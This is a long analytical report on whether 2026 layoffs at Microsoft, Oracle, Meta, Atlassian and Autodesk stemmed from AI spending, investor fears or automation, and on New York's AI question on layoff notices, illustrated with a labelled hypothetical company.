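Layoffs followed in July. Microsoft planned to cut about 2.5% of its roughly 220,000 employees, or 5,500 people, including some in sales, consulting and the Xbox games business, according to a Business Insider report relayed by Barth (2026). The round was smaller than the previous July's, which had been nearly 4%, partly because so many people had taken the buyout. Counting only the layoffs therefore understates Microsoft's cuts, which come to about 8,500 jobs with the buyout included.

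Fortune gave two reasons for Microsoft's July plan. The company was controlling costs while AI took a growing share of its budget, which is reallocation. It was also under pressure from investors who feared that AI would replace the kind of software it sells, which is competitive pressure. Its shares had fallen 20% since January.

Microsoft's workforce, however, stopped growing before its AI spending took off. A table in HCAMag's *Microsoft offers to buy out 7% of its workforce* (2026) shows 221,000 employees in both fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2023, when capital expenditure was only 12% or 13% of revenue. By fiscal 2025 that share had risen to 23%, and headcount was 228,000. In the quarter to September 2026, capital expenditure was $45.2 billion, or 49% of revenue of $92.3 billion, according to figures in Bishop's *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (2026). The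 older and newer figures may treat leased equipment differently, but that could hardly explain such a large rise. AI spending can help explain why Microsoft's workforce started shrinking, but not why it stopped growing in 2022.

### Oracle and the figure of 21,000

Oracle became known for its databases and business software, and now also rents computing power to AI companies. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model at an Oracle site in Abilene, Texas. Oracle's workforce fell 13%, from about 162,000 at the end of May 2025 to 141,000 a year later.

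Most reports give 21,000 as the number of Oracle layoffs, but that figure is the net change in headcount over Oracle's fiscal year. It counts people who resigned or retired as well as those laid off, and it subtracts everyone Oracle hired. *Oracle lays off undisclosed number of employees in restructuring* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company was still hiring for AI and data-centre roles during its September cuts. If Oracle had hired 4,000 people during the fiscal year, 25,000 would have had to leave for headcount to fall by 21,000.

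A figure of about 25,000 also circulates, and it could be right in that sense. It could also be an early estimate. In March, when Oracle was dismissing people by email, news reports put the number between 10,000 and 30,000, according to Engadget's *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year* (2026). A third possibility is that the figure includes later cuts on top of the 21,000. Oracle disclosed on 11 September that its restructuring would cost $700 million more than planned, bringing the total to about $2.8 billion, according to Stanciuc's *Oracle has set aside $700M more for job cuts* (2026). A new round of cuts began the following Monday.

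Oracle's severance and other exit costs came to $1.84 billion in fiscal 2026, according to Cyprus Mail (2026), or about $88,000 for each of the 21,000 jobs. At that rate, another $700 million would pay for about 8,000 more departures, so a total of 25,000 or more by the autumn is plausible. Only the 21,000 figure has a firm source, and it is best read as the fall in Oracle's headcount, since nobody outside the company knows how many of those employees it laid off.

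Some of Oracle's 21,000 cuts happened in the second half of 2025, so they don't belong in a count of 2026 layoffs. Many were also outside the United States. Kanchwala, in *Oracle Has Begun Another Round Of Layoffs*, puts the cuts in India at around 12,000, which would leave at most 9,000 for all other countries. Yet the Financial Times' figure of nearly 50,000 cuts at Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft probably includes all 21,000. Adding Amazon's 16,000 and Meta's 8,000 would bring the total to 45,000, leaving nearly 5,000, which is about the size of Microsoft's July layoffs.

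### How wages and data centres affect profit

Wages reduce a company's profit in the year it pays them, but the cost of a data centre is spread over the years the company uses it. Accountants treat the purchase as an exchange of cash for an asset, then deduct part of the cost from profit each year as the asset wears out or becomes obsolete, a charge called depreciation. The cash leaves when the company pays the builder and the chip supplier, but most of the effect on profit comes later.

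To see how this affects jobs, suppose Tillbrook, the invented hotel-software company, has sales of $250 million, pays its 1,000 employees $150 million and spends $50 million on everything else. Its profit is $50 million, or 20% of sales. It then buys $50 million of servers that will last five years.

The purchase uses up all the cash the business generated that year, but it reduces profit by only $10 million, to $40 million. The profit margin falls from 20% to 16%. If Tillbrook then cuts 50 jobs, it saves $7.5 million a year and the margin rises to 19%. That saving equals 15% of the price of the servers but 75% of the first year's depreciation.

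In the second year Tillbrook buys another $50 million of servers. It now has two sets to write down, so depreciation doubles to $20 million, and unless the servers bring in new sales the margin drops to 15%. Restoring it to 19% would take nearly 70 more job cuts. A company that keeps buying equipment this way feels the pressure on its payroll every year, which may be one reason why the layoffs in this industry come in rounds. (The example leaves out tax and severance.)

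Meta is at an early stage of this process. Its depreciation and amortisation (a similar charge for assets such as patents) was $6.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $4.3 billion a year earlier. Its capital expenditure that quarter was $31.1 billion, nearly five times as much. Depreciation will keep rising for years as Meta puts the new equipment to use, even if its capital expenditure never increases again.

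### What the savings could pay for

If each of the 50,000 jobs cut at Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft cost $300,000 a year in pay, shares, benefits and office space, the cuts would save $15 billion a year. PYMNTS puts 2026 AI spending by those four companies and Alphabet at $800 billion or more, so the savings would cover less than 2% of it. They would cover all of it only if each job had cost at least $16 million a year.

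The $300,000 cost per job is an assumption, and the comparison is slightly unfair because it includes Alphabet's spending but not its job cuts. Neither problem changes the conclusion. Doubling the cost per job raises the share to just under 4%. If Alphabet accounts for a quarter of the spending, excluding it raises the original share to 2.5%.

Melissa Otto, head of research at S&P Global's Visible Alpha, which compiles analysts' forecasts, expected the industry's capital expenditure to reach $790 billion in 2026, up from $404 billion in 2025 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Analysts had raised their 2026 forecast for Meta alone by more than $14 billion since April, which is nearly as much as a year's savings from cutting all 50,000 jobs.

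In October Meta narrowed its guidance for 2026 capital expenditure, which covers AI infrastructure and other long-lived assets, to between $135 billion and $145 billion. If each job cost Meta $300,000 a year, the 9,000 it cut in January and May would save $2.7 billion a year, or about 2% of the guidance. This probably understates the saving, because stock awards alone cost Meta an average of about $180,000 per employee in the first half of the year, although its highly paid AI researchers must pull that average up. At $600,000 a job, the saving would be $5.4 billion, or 4%. Even if Meta dismissed all of its 75,000 employees, at $300,000 each it would save only about a sixth of what it planned to spend.

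The table repeats the calculation for each company. It uses the midpoint of the latest guidance for Meta and Oracle, and the figure Fortune reported in July for Microsoft. The last column shows three months of savings as a percentage of the latest quarter's revenue, which is roughly how many percentage points the cuts add to the company's profit margin.

| Company | Jobs cut | Yearly saving at $300,000 each | Yearly capital expenditure | Saving as share of expenditure | Saving as share of revenue |
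|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 9,000 | $2.7 billion | $140 billion | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Microsoft | 8,500 | $2.6 billion | $190 billion | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Oracle | 21,000 | $6.3 billion | $92.5 billion | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The layoffs at Meta and Microsoft, then, could not have funded the data-centre construction, and other sources of money are more likely. Meta spent $22.9 billion buying back its own shares in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026, which freed about 17 times as much cash as the job cuts would save in six months. Meta also borrowed $24.9 billion in the second quarter. Microsoft had forecast more than $50 billion of capital expenditure for the quarter to September but spent at least $4.8 billion less, a gap almost twice the annual savings from the year's job cuts.

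The effect on profit is larger, though still modest. Meta's savings would come to $675 million a quarter, about a third of the $2 billion increase in its quarterly depreciation over a year. Its operating margin halved over the year to 20% in the third quarter, mainly because of a $10 billion legal settlement. Without the settlement, the margin would have been about 35%, still five percentage points lower than a year earlier. The job cuts would add back about one point.

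Severance also delays savings of this kind. Meta's severance bill for the May cut was $1.18 billion, or nearly $150,000 a person. That offsets about the first six months of savings, so the cut could do little for Meta's profit before 2027.

### Why Oracle is different

Oracle expects to spend $90 billion to $95 billion on buildings and equipment in the fiscal year that ends in May 2027, about as much as its expected revenue of at least $90 billion. Microsoft took in more than $90 billion in revenue in the quarter to September alone.

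Oracle's free cash flow, the money generated from its operations minus what it spends on property and equipment, was negative $23.7 billion in fiscal 2026, according to The Next Web's *Oracle cut 21,000 jobs this year* (2026). The company covered the gap with outside financing. In its annual results release, Oracle (2026) reported raising $43 billion in debt and $5 billion from selling shares, and said it expected to raise about $40 billion more in fiscal 2027. By the end of August it owed $125 billion. It had less cash and a lower credit rating than its larger cloud rivals, according to a CNBC report summarised in 凤凰网's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026).

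Meta's free cash flow also turned negative in the third quarter, by $2.1 billion, and its long-term debt had risen to $83.7 billion by the end of June. But at that point it held $90.3 billion in cash and securities, enough to repay it all. It could have kept the 9,000 employees by borrowing a little more or selling some of those securities. Oracle had fewer choices. It had told investors that it did not expect to issue more debt in calendar 2026, so it would have to raise any further money that year by selling shares. Its share price had fallen 22% since January, and saving on wages reduced the amount of stock it had to sell at the lower price.

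The savings were also large relative to Oracle's profit. The $300,000 assumption is surely too high because Oracle made so many of its cuts in India, but even at half that, it would save about $3.2 billion a year, or about four percentage points of its margin. Stanciuc reported that Hilary Maxson, Oracle's chief financial officer, told analysts that "simplification and efficiency actions" were helping to protect margins. Those margins were also under pressure from Oracle's traditional software business, where revenue fell 3% in the quarter to August.

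Wage savings can also support debt much larger than the savings themselves. At an assumed interest rate of 6%, $3.2 billion a year covers the interest on more than $50 billion, which is more than Oracle borrowed in fiscal 2026. So although the layoffs don't save enough to pay for the data centres directly, they can help Oracle keep up payments on the loans that fund them. Comparing a year's savings with a year's construction spending leaves out this effect.

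Still, even at Oracle, savings of $3.2 billion to $6.3 billion are only 13% to 27% of the cash shortfall in fiscal 2026, so it is an exaggeration to say that the layoffs paid for AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Oracle told staff on Monday that Monday was their last working day*, cites a much higher estimate of $8 billion to $10 billion a year from analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen. That would be $380,000 to $480,000 for each of the 21,000 jobs, which is hard to believe if more than half were in India. TD Cowen may have assumed many more cuts.

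Oracle expects no more than $70 billion of its planned capital expenditure to be a net cash cost, according to *甲骨文电话会*, 龙's report on the company's September call with analysts. Oracle would therefore avoid paying at least $20 billion of the total in cash, three times the higher estimate of the savings from its job cuts. Under some newer contracts, customers pay in advance or bring their own hardware.

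### Whether AI also did the work at Oracle

Oracle is unusual in having said in a regulatory filing that its use of AI led to job cuts. It wrote in its annual report that "the adoption and deployment of AI technologies across our operations" had resulted in workforce reductions and might lead to more. Companies can face lawsuits over misleading statements in these reports, so the sentence deserves more weight than a remark on a podcast. But Oracle didn't say how many of the cuts resulted from AI, and it also listed management and product changes, performance issues and strategic shifts among its reasons for adjusting the workforce.

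Some former employees believe that AI was meant to replace them. A strategist who had worked at Oracle for more than a decade told the Financial Times, in an article republished by The Irish Times, that the company had pressured staff to use AI. "They were using us to train something that [would] ultimately replace us," she said. She learned by email that she had lost her job. The newspaper gave her the pseudonym Lindsay because she was in a legal dispute with Oracle, but did not say what the dispute was about. Oracle did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

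Her account is evidence of what Oracle asked its employees to do. It fits anticipation better than substitution, since staff who are still training a system are presumably still doing the work. It can't show whether the system later took over her job, because she was no longer there. Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the Financial Times that he had seen no compelling evidence that companies like these were "automating a lot of work".

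Oracle did not mention AI in its September emails to the employees it laid off. It told them that it had eliminated their roles "as part of a broader organizational change" and that that day was their last. Several teams reportedly lost more than a tenth of their members. Workers worried about their severance, according to Chowdhury's *‘We are grateful’* (2026). In October Oracle expanded a voluntary programme that offered US staff six weeks of severance, according to Chowdhury's *Oracle expands voluntary separation program for eligible US workers* (2026). Microsoft's volunteers received between 8 and 39 weeks of base pay, according to AllMind's *Microsoft employees learn details of voluntary retirement package*. Oracle's smaller offer is what one would expect from a company short of cash.

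Oracle can't dismiss people this abruptly in every country. About 92,000 of its 141,000 employees work outside the United States. In the European Union, an employer planning large-scale redundancies must first consult workers' representatives about avoiding or reducing them, then notify the authorities and wait at least 30 days. In October 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that dismissals are invalid if the employer fails to notify the authorities, and that the employer can't correct the failure afterwards. In Romania, where Oracle employs about 4,000 people, it cut around 500 jobs in June 2026 after roughly 400 in late 2025. Because of the EU rules, some of the cuts covered by the extra $700 million may come months after the American ones.

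### Did AI spending cause the cuts?

The layoffs at Meta and Microsoft did not make their AI spending possible. The 2% figure doesn't show whether the companies would have made the layoffs without that spending, though their critics and defenders both use it as if it did.

A company whose costs are rising fast may make cuts it would not otherwise have made, even if they save very little compared with the expense that prompted them. Meta's managers had a specific reason to look for savings. In July the company was still telling investors that its operating income for 2026 would exceed that of 2025, while its costs were growing twice as fast as its revenue.

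Moving money from payroll to AI is a weaker explanation for the layoffs if the company would have cut jobs anyway. Microsoft eliminated 15,000 jobs in 2025 and has made large cuts repeatedly since 2023, so it would likely have cut some jobs in 2026 regardless of its AI spending. Meta had already laid off a large part of its staff in 2022 and 2023 to become more efficient. AI spending probably made the 2026 cuts larger at both companies, but their accounts don't show by how much.

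Oracle spent $374 million on severance and other exit costs in fiscal 2025 and about five times as much in fiscal 2026. If restructuring in fiscal 2025 was at its ordinary level, and each departure cost about the same in both years, that level accounts for about a fifth of the job cuts in fiscal 2026. AI could account for most of the rest, through the cost of the data centres or through the tools Oracle mentions in its filing. This rough estimate is an upper limit, because the decline in Oracle's older software business could also have led to more cuts.

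Oracle was building data centres because customers had signed contracts worth $664 billion that it had yet to fulfil, and demand for AI computing was driving its growth. Its managers chose to borrow, and they might have borrowed just as much to buy another company and then cut the same jobs, in which case AI would be incidental. But it's hard to name another project in 2026 that could have led Oracle to spend its entire yearly revenue on equipment. Without the demand for AI computing, Oracle would have had no reason to take on so much debt, and much less pressure to cut its wage bill.

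Spending on AI therefore caused many of Oracle's job cuts. The people who left have little reason to expect their jobs back when construction slows, because depreciation on the data centres and interest on Oracle's debt will continue for years after the company has finished paying for the buildings and equipment.

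## Atlassian, Autodesk and how investors respond to AI-linked cuts

Atlassian and Autodesk sell software to other companies. In early 2026 many investors began to think AI would make such software much less valuable, and by March Atlassian's shares had fallen by more than half since January. Atlassian cut 1,600 jobs that month, although its revenue was growing by more than 20% a year. If the investors' fear led to the cuts, then AI caused the layoffs even though it did none of the employees' work.

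### Why software shares fell

Most business software is now "software as a service" (SaaS), which customers use over the internet and usually pay for monthly, with a fee for each employee who has an account. Dina (2026), in *Atlassian defies the 'SaaSpocalypse' with a 39% surge*, describes the fear that companies would use AI to build their own tools and stop paying for SaaS. Software companies could also lose revenue from customers that keep the software, because fewer employees need accounts if AI agents do more of the work.

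On 12 January, Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work, and on 30 January it released 11 plugins that adapt it to particular kinds of work. An S&P index of software and services companies fell 25% between 12 January and 23 February. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic's latest products cause stock market slump as traditional SaaS offerings questioned* (2026) put the loss at about $1 trillion in the two weeks from 28 January. Dubach, in *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox*, gives a figure of about $2 trillion. He also notes that a fund of software shares had fallen 32% from its peak the previous September, so the decline began well before the plugins.

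The plugins ran only in a trial version for Macs, so they can't have taken much business from anyone by early February. Investors were reacting to what they expected later products to do. Such expectations can move a share price a lot, because a share's value depends on profits many years ahead.

Tillbrook, the invented hotel-software company, makes a profit of $50 million a year. If investors expect that profit to last forever and want an 8% return, the company is worth $625 million. If they decide that AI will wipe out the business after ten years, its value falls by 46% to about $336 million, even though it has not lost any hotel customers.

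Suppose Tillbrook then cuts 100 jobs and saves $15 million a year. Over the ten years that investors still expect the company to last, the saving is worth about $100 million, so the cut recovers roughly a third of the loss. But the same cut would have looked profitable before the scare, so Tillbrook must have had a reason to keep those people. Perhaps they were developing products that would earn money in the 2040s. Investors who doubt that the company will last that long place no value on that work.

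A low share price also hurts a company that has no plans to sell shares. Software companies pay employees partly in stock, so when the price halves, they must grant twice as many shares to keep pay the same or make up the difference in cash. A low price attracts activist investors and potential acquirers, who often want lower costs.

Dubach cites Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, who objected that investors were marking down companies that build data centres because AI might earn too little, while marking down software companies because AI would be so powerful. Both could be true if AI made software very cheap and competition passed most of the benefit to customers, though Dubach concludes that they can't be. Still, the objection is a fair reason not to treat the fall in share prices as a measurement of what AI can do.

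### Atlassian

Atlassian makes software that teams use to track projects (Jira) and to write and share documents (Confluence). On 11 March its chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, announced in a memo that the company would cut about 10% of its staff (Atlassian, 2026). He wrote that the cuts were meant to "self-fund further investment in AI and enterprise sales", meaning sales to large organisations, and to strengthen the company's finances.

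Atlassian had little trouble selling its software. It had reported revenue of $1,586 million for the last quarter before the cut. The table gives year-over-year growth for each quarter, from Atlassian's *Shareholder letter Q4 FY26* (2026) and, for the last row, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Atlassian Q1 2027* (2026).

| Quarter ending | Total revenue growth | Cloud revenue growth |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 21% | 26% |
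| December 2025 | 23% | 26% |
| March 2026 | 32% | 29% |
| June 2026 | 28% | 31% |
| September 2026 | 24% | 31% |

Cloud revenue is a better guide to Atlassian's growth than total revenue. Atlassian is phasing out the version of its software that customers run on their own servers, and accounting rules let it record more of the revenue from those contracts upfront, which inflated total revenue in 2026. Cloud growth sped up after the cut. Atlassian attributed this partly to customers adding Jira and Confluence users, although investors had feared that customers would have fewer users.

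Bloomberg's *Atlassian to Reduce 1,600 Jobs in the Latest AI-Linked Cuts* (2026) also mentioned a wider slowdown in the industry after the pandemic. The growth figures make that a weaker explanation for Atlassian's cuts than the share price. Cannon-Brookes did not mention the share price in the memo, but he wrote that the "bar" for software companies had gone up on growth, profitability and speed. This sounds much more like a demand from investors than from customers.

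Atlassian could have paid for its AI work by buying back fewer shares, although "self-fund" suggests that it needed the money from the layoffs. Cutting 1,600 jobs would save $480 million a year at the $300,000 a job used above for Meta and Microsoft. The company spent $1.8 billion on buybacks in the fiscal year to June 2026, including $348 million in the quarter after the layoffs. It could not easily have spent more on AI, kept everyone, continued the buybacks and also shown investors the profit it had promised them. Atlassian made an operating profit of $211 million in the quarter to June, its first in more than two years, after a loss of $28 million a year earlier. The layoffs could account for up to half of that improvement.

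More than 900 of the jobs were in research and development, according to The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO* (2026). AI tools can most plausibly do the work of engineers, so AI may have replaced some of these employees. Cannon-Brookes wrote that "AI replaces people" was not the company's approach, but he admitted that AI reduced the number of people it needed in some areas. The August letter attributes part of a rise in gross margin to more efficient customer support, though it does not credit AI with the gain. Atlassian also tried to keep its graduates, which would be odd if it thought AI could do the simplest work.

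SaaStr calculated that Atlassian, which wanted to add sales jobs, increased its sales and marketing spending by 36% in the fiscal year, while revenue grew 26%. That spending includes advertising, and eight months of the fiscal year came before the cut, so the increase doesn't show how many salespeople the company hired afterwards. Hiring across the company slowed. Before the layoffs, Cannon-Brookes predicted that Atlassian would employ more engineers in five years. If it does, the 2026 cut will look more like a change of staff than a permanent reduction.

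AI probably caused most of Atlassian's cut of 1,600 jobs that spring, or at least brought it forward, through competitive pressure and the company's wish to spend more on AI products. Atlassian had gone more than two years without an operating profit, and shareholders would have lost patience eventually even without AI. But its growth was steady, and investors' expectations of what AI would do to its products changed suddenly in early 2026.

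The fear looks exaggerated for Atlassian. Its shares jumped by as much as 39% after the August results, recovering most of the year's losses, though the company did not restore the 1,600 jobs it had cut. HubSpot, which sells marketing software, fell 19% the same week after a weak forecast, so investors were still worried about the industry.

### Autodesk

Autodesk makes design software for architects, engineers and animators. On 22 January it announced about 1,000 job cuts, 7% of its staff, mostly in customer-facing sales roles. Reuters' *Autodesk cuts 7% of workforce to redirect investments to AI, cloud* (2026) reported that the shares had already fallen 13% that year. But revenue was rising in every part of the company, according to *Autodesk lays off a further 1,000 staff* (Thacker, 2026), and Autodesk expected the year's results to beat the top of its own forecast.

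Autodesk's chief executive, Andrew Anagnost, listed his reasons for the cuts in order of importance in *Organizational update to our employees* (2026). The first was to finish a two-year overhaul of how the company sells, the second was to invest in AI, cloud products and the underlying platform, and the third was to change corporate departments. He denied that the cuts were "an effort to replace people with AI" or a response to the external environment.

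The dates support Anagnost's denial that outside events forced the cuts, although a chief executive whose shares are falling has a reason to deny it. Autodesk began the overhaul in early 2025 by cutting 9% of its staff. He said at the time, in remarks quoted by Verdict, that the company had moved to subscriptions, started billing customers directly and let them serve themselves. Customers who renew on a website need less of a salesperson's time, with or without AI. The second cut also came eight days before the Cowork plugins and before much of the fall in software shares.

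Autodesk would therefore probably have cut most of the 1,000 jobs even without AI. It may have cut a minority of them to reallocate money, since it committed "a portion" of the savings to strategic priorities in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The filing does not give the size of that portion or describe the jobs the money would create.

News organisations described Autodesk's announcement differently. Reuters put AI in its headline, while Bloomberg's headline was *Autodesk to Cut About 7% of Staff Amid Sales Reorganization Push* (2026). Schnitger Corp's *Autodesk to RIF 7% of staff* (2026), by an industry analyst, stressed that the filing did not give AI replacing people as a reason. Someone compiling a list of AI-linked layoffs from headlines could include or omit Autodesk, depending on which ones they read.

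### Do investors reward AI-linked cuts?

People who think companies are relabelling layoffs as AI-driven often argue that investors reward job cuts made because of AI, and that executives know this and so cite AI whatever the real reason. Carl-Benedikt Frey, the Oxford researcher who doubted that tech companies were automating much work, told the Financial Times that many of the cuts were an attempt to "impress" investors.

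Block is the best-known example of investors rewarding a job cut. Its shares rose nearly 18% the day after it announced the cut. The Financial Times, in the August 2026 article that The Irish Times republished, also names the networking equipment maker Cisco among the companies whose shares rose significantly after they announced job cuts and a new strategy.

These rises are hard to interpret because the companies announced other good news with the layoffs. Block reported strong results on the same day, and Cisco made its cuts while reporting record profits. Autodesk's shares gained 4.8% on the day of its announcement (Barchart, 2026), but the company said in the same filing that its results would beat its forecast. Autodesk had also denied replacing anyone with AI. Atlassian, which put AI in the first line of its explanation, gained only about 2% in late trading, according to *More Tech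 Layoffs* (Ekpotu, 2026).

The Financial Times also found that fewer than half of the job-cut announcements in the previous year led to a rise in the share price the following day. Shares in companies that cited AI as a factor did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, over the next 30 trading days.

The next-day figure doesn't show that investors disliked the cuts. Any share rises on about half of all days, so "fewer than half" is close to what would happen if investors ignored the announcements. The figure also leaves out the size of the moves. If four companies out of ten gain 18%, 2%, 2% and 2%, and the other six lose 1% each, most have fallen but the average is a gain of 1.8%. For some companies, the next day may also be the wrong one to measure. Autodesk published its news before the market opened, so investors could respond that same day.

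The 30-day figure is more striking, but the companies that cut jobs may already have been weak. Many of them sold software, and software shares were falling faster than the Nasdaq for reasons unrelated to layoffs. The 30 trading days after Autodesk's announcement ran to early March and covered almost all of the winter sell-off. A software company that had laid off nobody would probably have trailed the index then too. Managers may also cut jobs because they know bad results are coming, in which case the shares fall because of those results.

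Financial economists use event studies to address part of this problem. They estimate how much a share would have moved anyway, given the rest of the market, and subtract that from the actual movement. Autodesk was up 3% during the day when the Nasdaq was up about 0.5%, so a simple event study would put the effect of its news at about 2.5 percentage points. Testing the argument about AI also requires comparing AI-linked cuts with cuts of similar size, at similar companies, that had another stated reason. The Financial Times compared the companies with an index, so its figures can't show whether mentioning AI helped or hurt their share prices.

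Still, the analysis is enough to reject the simple version of the first premise, because an executive who cites AI can't count on a higher share price the next day or six weeks later.

### Why executives might cite AI anyway

The argument requires only that executives expected a reward. Those planning cuts in early 2026 could not have read an analysis published in August, but they would all have heard about Block, because an 18% gain in a day gets far more attention than a 1% drop. Atlassian announced its cut 12 days after Block's jump. Choosing 1,600 people takes longer than that, so the jump more likely influenced how Atlassian presented the cut than whether it made one.

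Citing AI can benefit a company even when its shares fall. Suppose a company has already decided to lay people off, and its shares would fall 4% if it admitted to weak sales but only 1% if it cited a plan involving AI. Citing AI would reduce the fall by three percentage points, but an outsider would see only that investors did not reward the layoff. Some executives may also care more about their board than about the next day's share price. There is little direct evidence of what executives expect, though, and Frey's remark is an expert's opinion about their motives.

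The last premise, that executives therefore cite AI, fits only some of them. Anagnost denied that AI was replacing people, and Amazon mostly denied that AI was behind its cuts. Cannon-Brookes presented AI as something to invest in and played down replacement. If executives believed that investors would reward any layoff attributed to AI, more of them would probably have said that AI was doing the work. However, they also have to consider the remaining employees, who may not want to hear that.

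Even if all three premises were true, they wouldn't show that a particular cut had another cause, because a company that really had replaced people with AI would be just as keen to tell investors. The incentive does make the explanation less informative. Suppose that AI causes half of all layoffs, and that companies cite it in 90% of those cases and in 60% of the others. AI would then have caused 60% of the layoffs that companies blame on it, so hearing the explanation would raise the probability that AI was the cause only from 50% to 60%.

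Frey's point about impressing investors may also apply to cuts that AI did prompt. Investors who fear that AI will destroy a software company want to see lower costs and a plan for AI. A chief executive who cuts jobs to reassure them is responding to AI, even if no software has taken over any work. That seems to be roughly what happened at Atlassian. It would be relabelling if the company had been planning to cut the same jobs before investors became worried. That was largely true at Autodesk, but its chief executive gave the sales overhaul as his main reason, while headlines emphasised AI.

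## New York's layoff notices, which ask employers about AI

Since March 2025, New York's official form for announcing a mass layoff has included a question about "technological innovation or automation". In almost a year, 162 employers filed more than 750 notices covering nearly 28,300 employees, and none of them gave AI as a reason, according to GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* Employers across the country publicly attributed more than 50,000 job cuts to AI in 2025. The form is too limited for this contrast to show that executives were crediting AI in front of investors for layoffs that had other causes, but it does offer some evidence that New York employers had rarely openly replaced workers with AI by early 2026.

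### The question and who has to answer it

Governor Kathy Hochul proposed the question in January 2025. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, reported that her proposal would also have required employers whose layoffs were due to AI to give the workers access to training. In March, the state's Department of Labor added a checkbox to an existing form, a change that Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) called minimal. An employer that ticks the box then selects the technologies it has implemented, such as AI or robotics.

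Published accounts of the question on New York's layoff notices use the phrase "technological innovation or automation" but word the rest differently. *New York WARN Act* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the question as whether technology contributed to the layoffs. Entrepreneur describes it as whether technology is a reason for them, and *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) as whether the job losses are related to technology. A company that cut 100 jobs, five of them because of a chatbot, would have to answer yes to the first version but might reasonably answer no to the second.

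New York required layoff notices before it began asking employers about AI. Private employers with at least 50 full-time staff in the state must give 90 days' notice of a closing that affects 25 or more people, a layoff of 25 or more people who make up at least a third of the site's workforce, or any layoff of 250 or more. Federal law requires 60 days' notice and applies to employers with at least 100 employees, as SHRM explained. An employer that fails to give notice in New York faces a penalty of $500 a day and owes its workers up to 60 days of back pay and benefits.

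Employment lawyers Gutstein and Uddin call the AI checkbox mandatory but list no separate penalty for answering it incorrectly. The question is not in the statute, and by August 2025 the state labor department had not defined "artificial intelligence" for it. National Law Review warned that employers may doubt whether they have to answer.

The thresholds exclude many layoffs. If Tillbrook, the invented hotel-software company, had all 1,000 employees at one site in New York, it could cut 100 without filing a notice, because 100 is less than a third of the site and less than 250. A company that cut a tenth of its staff evenly, roughly as Meta did in May 2026, would have to file only for sites with 2,500 people or more. The notices also don't cover jobs that a company leaves empty after someone resigns, which is how Salesforce says it shrank much of its support team.

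### What employers answered

Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley filed notices without ticking the box for AI or automation, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). Employers' stated reasons included economic circumstances, the end of a contract, bankruptcy, the sale of the business and relocation. National Law Review reported in May that still no employer had cited AI or automation in a notice. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) repeated this finding on 3 December, but described it as the result for the year since the change, so it may not cover notices filed after the spring.

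The 750 notices represent far fewer separate decisions, because companies often file one for each site. LayoffTracker reproduces a notice that Amazon filed for seven employees at a single Manhattan address on 28 October 2025, the day it announced 14,000 corporate job cuts. The 162 employers are a better measure of how many companies were asked about AI. The number of workers covered was ordinary. In 2019, before the pandemic, New York employers filed 430 notices covering 27,858 workers, according to Finger Lakes Daily News.

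None of the three well-known companies clearly contradicted itself. Amazon comes closest, because it mentioned AI when it announced the cuts, but its chief executive's denial two days later is consistent with the unticked box. HR Grapevine reports only that the two banks had discussed adopting AI tools. A bank that uses AI widely can still lay people off because it has fewer deals to work on.

None of New York's 162 employers ticked the box for AI. Nationally, employers attributed 4.5% of the job cuts announced in 2025 to AI. If each New York employer had a 4.5% chance of ticking the box, about seven would be expected to do so, and the chance of none doing so would be less than one in a thousand. But a few very large announcements make up most of the national figure, so the share of employers citing AI must be lower than the share of jobs. If it was 1%, the chance of no employer ticking the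 box would be about one in five. A Gallup poll published in June 2026 found that 1% of laid-off workers gave AI as the main reason for losing their jobs, although workers don't always know why their employer chose them.

The count GovTech reported also ended too early to be much evidence about 2026, because more than 90% of the cuts employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of that year came after February.

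### Does the empty box expose relabelling?

According to the argument for relabelling, companies have to be more careful about crediting AI on a legal notice than in an interview, where an executive doesn't have to prove the claim and investors may like to hear it. SkillSyncer, a layoff tracker, counted 267 layoffs in the first half of 2026 and found that 56% of the employers had cited AI or automation as a contributing cause, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). If AI were really contributing to so many layoffs, some of the 162 employers in New York should have said so on the form. None did, so the public claims are probably false.

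Employers in fact have more to lose by ticking the box than by leaving it empty. Leaving it empty takes no effort, and since there is no definition to violate, an employer who did so would rarely be caught in a clear lie. Ticking it means naming the technology, and the first company to do so would probably make the news. Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a human-resources software company, told Bloomberg that there was "real reputational risk" in attributing a layoff to AI. Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) reproduces her remarks.

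If ten of the 162 employers had replaced workers with software, and each had an even chance of admitting it, all ten would leave the box empty only about once in a thousand times. If each had a one in ten chance of admitting it, that would happen about a third of the time. The result therefore depends heavily on employers' willingness to tick the box, which nobody has measured. Lawyers may privately advise against ticking it, but Gutstein and Uddin's published advice is to review whether AI played a role and to document the decision.

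Oracle attributed workforce reductions to its use of AI in its annual report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, so companies don't always stop crediting AI when a statement is official. A false statement there can be much more expensive than one on New York's form. Whether a company credits AI may depend more on the audience than on how official the statement is. Shareholders reading an annual report may welcome savings from AI, while a layoff notice goes to the employees, their representatives and local officials.

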